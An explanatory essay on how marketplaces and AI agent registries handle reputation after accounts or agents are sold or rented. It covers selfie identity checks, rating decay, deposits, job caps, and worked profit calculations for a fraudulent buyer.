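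Taxi and delivery apps check for a change of person more directly. Uber (2017) describes a system that asks randomly chosen drivers for a selfie and compares it with their profile photo. If the faces don't match, Uber blocks the driver while it investigates. In the first six months, "well over 99%" of drivers passed, and unclear profile photos caused most mismatches.

That pass rate does not measure how many impostors the test catches. If 100,000 drivers took the test and 1,000 failed, more than 500 of the failures would be false alarms, and the results would not show how many of the others were impostors. The results also would not show how many of the 99,000 who passed were account owners who took the selfie and then handed the phone to someone renting the account. Idena's paid participants defeated a much harder test in much the same way.

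Uber has since made such arrangements more difficult. Its *Strengthening our processes to verify driver and courier identity in the US* (2025) describes selfie checks at unpredictable times, including between trips, and extra checks when several devices use one account. Customers can report a driver who doesn't match the photo, and trained staff review suspected fraud before Uber acts on the account. Uber doesn't say how many rented accounts these measures catch or how many honest drivers they block. In June 2026, CBS News' *Who's really at your door?* reported that food delivery drivers in California were still using rented or stolen accounts.

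British figures also don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many accounts people were sharing. NotLtd's *Deliveroo sacks over 100 riders in crackdown on illegal workers* reports that Deliveroo had removed 105 riders since April 2024 for illegally sharing accounts. The Independent reports that right-to-work checks on account holders and their registered substitutes led three delivery apps to act on thousands of accounts. In 2025, Just Eat agreed to run its checks daily instead of monthly (The National, 2025). Daily checks should at least make renting less convenient, because the owner has to be available every day.

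A buying agent can't use a selfie to check who controls a translation agent, but it can test the agent's work. Nobody appears to have measured how reliably such tests reveal a change of control. If a new owner spoils one job in ten at random, a client has to check 22 jobs to have a 90% chance of finding a bad one (1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup> = 0.90). If the owner cheats only on jobs worth more than $100, $5 test jobs won't catch it, however many the client runs.

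### Reset, discount, label or keep

Once a registry knows about a handover, it has to decide what happens to the old ratings. RNWY favours a reset, in which a new operator must create a new agent and start from zero. The old ratings describe somebody else's conduct, and a cheat has no reason to buy a record that disappears on sale. But a reset also hurts honest buyers. Microsoft's guidance lists reorganisations and project handovers among the ordinary reasons for a transfer. A company that moved an agent to a subsidiary would lose the agent's record even if the same staff kept running the same software.

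A reset also gives both parties a reason to hide the sale. Let *V* be what the full record is worth to the buyer, δ the share of that value that survives a declared sale, *q* the chance that the registry discovers a hidden one, and *F* the penalty if it does. Assume that discovery also wipes out the record. Declaring the sale is then the better choice if

δ*V* > (1 − *q*)*V* − *qF*.

Suppose the record is worth $200 and the registry discovers a fifth of hidden sales. With no penalty, a hidden sale is worth $160 on average, so the parties will declare a sale only if the record keeps at least 80% of its value afterward. If declaring a sale resets the record completely, the penalty for hiding one has to exceed $800 before declaring is the better choice. A registry that can't detect hidden sales or collect penalties will therefore receive few declarations.

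As a compromise, a registry could discount ratings from before the sale, for example by counting each as a tenth of a rating. The translation agent would keep its average of 96, but its 140 old ratings would weigh as much as 14 new ones. A single new rating of zero would then pull the average below 90, compared with ten zeros without the discount. An honest buyer keeps the good score and can confirm it with a few good jobs, so declaring the sale does the buyer little harm. A cheat's score falls much sooner, although that doesn't help clients who ordered before the first bad rating.

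A registry can leave the score unchanged and add a label showing clients the date of the transfer, ideally with separate averages for the periods before and after. This suits a registry that can't tell whether a transfer was a sale, because the label records only that the transfer happened, but it works only if clients take notice of it.

Keeping an agent's whole reputation record makes sense if its principal hasn't changed. In the discussion thread for De Rossi and colleagues' standard, the developers of the draft ERC-8226 propose a separate record of the principal each agent acts for, with limits on what the agent may do, for how long and with how much money. A company could then replace the custodian that holds its key without appearing to have sold its agent. After a real sale, there is less reason to keep the reputation record, but there is still some if the buyer also gets the agent's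 software and leaves it unchanged.

ERC-8217's design could let reputation survive a sale. It gives the master object its own permanent identifier and suggests that reputation systems could attach their records to that identifier instead of the agent's registration. The ratings would then stay with the master object when collectors trade it.

No experiment or platform data compare these four rules, so the choice rests on argument. It seems most sensible to keep the record after a proven key change and discount it after a declared sale, because honest owners then have little reason to hide anything. A reset is better kept for hidden sales.

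### Making an old record less useful to a buyer

Since many sales will stay hidden, a marketplace can also limit what any record is worth to a buyer, for example by giving ratings less weight as they age. In August 2026, Bay (2026) announced in *Chrome Web Store updates* that extension ratings would focus on recent reviews. Google is also ending the "Featured" badge, which QuickLens kept after its sale. Google says higher standards across the store have made the badge less informative. Bay reports no effect on fraud for either change.

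A simple form of decay gives a rating that is *a* days old a weight of

2<sup>−*a*/*h*</sup>,

where *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of 90 days, a six-month-old rating counts for a quarter. This cuts the value of idle accounts that farmers have stored for years. It has almost no effect on an agent that was busy until the day of its sale.

Decay also makes ratings easier to fake, because a forger has less honest feedback to outweigh. If the rival's 140 honest ratings, which average 80, are all six months old, they weigh as much as 35 new ones. Matching the translation agent's 96 then takes 140 perfect fake ratings instead of 560. A marketplace that relies on decay therefore needs a stronger defence against fake ratings.

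A marketplace can also limit each score to one kind of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. Every verified job adds an entry that records the result, the time, how the job was checked and how strong that method is. Entries count for more when they are recent or based on a strong check, such as an expert's review.

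In their example, a client needs a security audit of a smart contract that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, plus ten security jobs that only automated scanners checked. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security audits, and experts who reviewed the audits judged 85% of them successful. The cards favour the newer agent, although a single overall score would favour the first. The marketplace could reject the first agent or require a larger deposit from it.

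Under this scheme, a cheat who bought the first agent couldn't use its 500 debugging jobs to win the audit, but one who bought the second agent could use its card, which would pass to the buyer intact. Dividing a record among cards also leaves fewer entries on each, which makes weakly checked cards easier to fake. Chishti and colleagues recognise that agents and verifiers may collude, and suggest assigning verifiers at random. Their framework is a design, and they report no experiment.

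An issuer can limit a credential in a similar way. For example, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that an AI consortium could certify an agent specifically for translating legal documents. The certificate would not be evidence of the agent's skill at medical translation, so a buyer could misuse it only in the market for legal translation.

Deposits and delayed payment target a cheat's income rather than its reputation score. An agent forfeits its deposit if a client proves fraud, and delayed payment gives the client time to complain before the agent is paid. The draft by De Rossi and colleagues leaves penalties to outside validation services. Digital Bytes reports that another standard, ERC-8183, adds arbitration and escrow. Deposits and delayed payment both need someone to settle disputes, and neither helps a client who never notices the harm.

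Limits on each action work whatever the agent's reputation, even when all its credentials are valid. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt, and a way to undo the action. Loosemore's reason is that a valid login shows who controls the account but doesn't prove that the customer made the request. This applies equally to purchased agents.

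### Which defence removes the buyer's profit

Suppose a cheat can buy the translation agent for $200 after it has been idle for 90 days. With no defences, the cheat can take 50 orders at $20 each before the first complaint drives clients away. The marketplace is considering three measures:

- Ratings have a half-life of 90 days, and orders fall in proportion to their weight, from 50 to 25.
- The agent must post a deposit of $300. Clients manage to prove fraud half the time, so the expected loss is $150.
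- No job can exceed $5, and the agent can have at most 20 unfinished jobs, so it can take at most $100.

| Measures in force | Money taken | Expected loss of deposit | Profit after paying $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $0 | $800 |
| Decay | $500 | $0 | $300 |
| Deposit | $1,000 | $150 | $650 |
| Decay and deposit | $500 | $150 | $150 |
| Cap | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| All three | $100 | $150 | −$250 |

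At this price, only the cap on unfinished jobs removes the profit, and it is enough on its own. Without it, the cheat could still take $250 from 50 jobs and keep $50.

But the price can fall. An owner who is leaving the business might accept $50, and the cap alone would then leave the cheat with a profit of $50. If the deposit is also in force, the cheat loses $50 on average even if the agent is free. In general, a purchase can't pay at any price if the expected loss of the deposit exceeds the most the cheat can take. If *C* is that maximum and *p* the chance that clients prove fraud, the deposit has to be larger than

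*C*/*p*,

which is $200 here. Decay makes no difference once the cap is in place, because even 25 orders are more than the cap allows.

These figures are invented, and no live agent marketplace has published results for such a combination. The least certain figure is probably the chance that a client can prove fraud. If clients could prove only one fraud in ten, the deposit would have to exceed $1,000.

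### What honest users pay

The same measures would be expensive for newcomers. Xiong and colleagues found that agents on Base with traceable payments had received an average of $16.74 over about three months. A $300 deposit is about 18 times that. The cap could also hold back good agents. If clients take a day to approve each job, an agent limited to $100 of unfinished work can't earn more than $100 a day.

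Chishti and colleagues suggest letting newcomers prove themselves on demonstration tasks or in a restricted test environment, but say the right balance still needs research. Lower limits for newcomers would also increase demand for established accounts. The Chrome Web Store now gives each publisher two extension slots by default and allows more based on the quality and use of its existing extensions. This rewards good work, but the extra slots also give an established publisher more to sell.

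Identity checks can cost honest people their income. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black Uber Eats courier in Oxfordshire, lost his account in 2021 over what the company called "continued mismatches" in his selfies, according to BBC's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. Britain's equality regulator helped fund his case, and he later received a settlement, according to EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. In 2021 a union alleged that darker-skinned workers were five times more likely to lose their jobs because of Uber's system, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Union battles Uber over face-technology system* (2021). Uber says that people review the decisions.

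Looking for shared accounts can also expose private information. The University of Birmingham's *Crackdown on 'illegal work'* describes a British plan for delivery apps to compare riders' accounts with lists of asylum accommodation. For AI agents, tracking hosts and devices could reveal a company's suppliers and working habits. Chishti and colleagues note that cryptographic proofs can hide sensitive data but take more computing, and that adding random noise to the data weakens the evidence.

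Regulators are pushing platforms to vet workers more closely, but also to avoid suspending accounts without good reason. Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026) reports that British right-to-work duties now extend to firms that use individual subcontractors, which gives delivery companies more reason to check who is working. Dobler's *Amazon, Uber und Instacart klagen gegen New Yorks Schutz vor grundlosen Kontosperren* (2026) reports that Amazon, Uber and Instacart are suing over a New York law against groundless account suspensions.

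Some account sharing is legitimate. British couriers are self-employed and may send a substitute (Duncan, 2024, *Deliveroo, Just Eat and Uber Eats agree to extra checks*). The apps can allow this by checking registered substitutes as well as account holders. Similarly, an agent registry could let an owner openly appoint operators without discounting the agent's ratings, provided the owner's deposit stays at risk for whatever those operators do. An owner could still rent out the agent by appointing the tenant as an operator, but would lose money if the tenant cheated.
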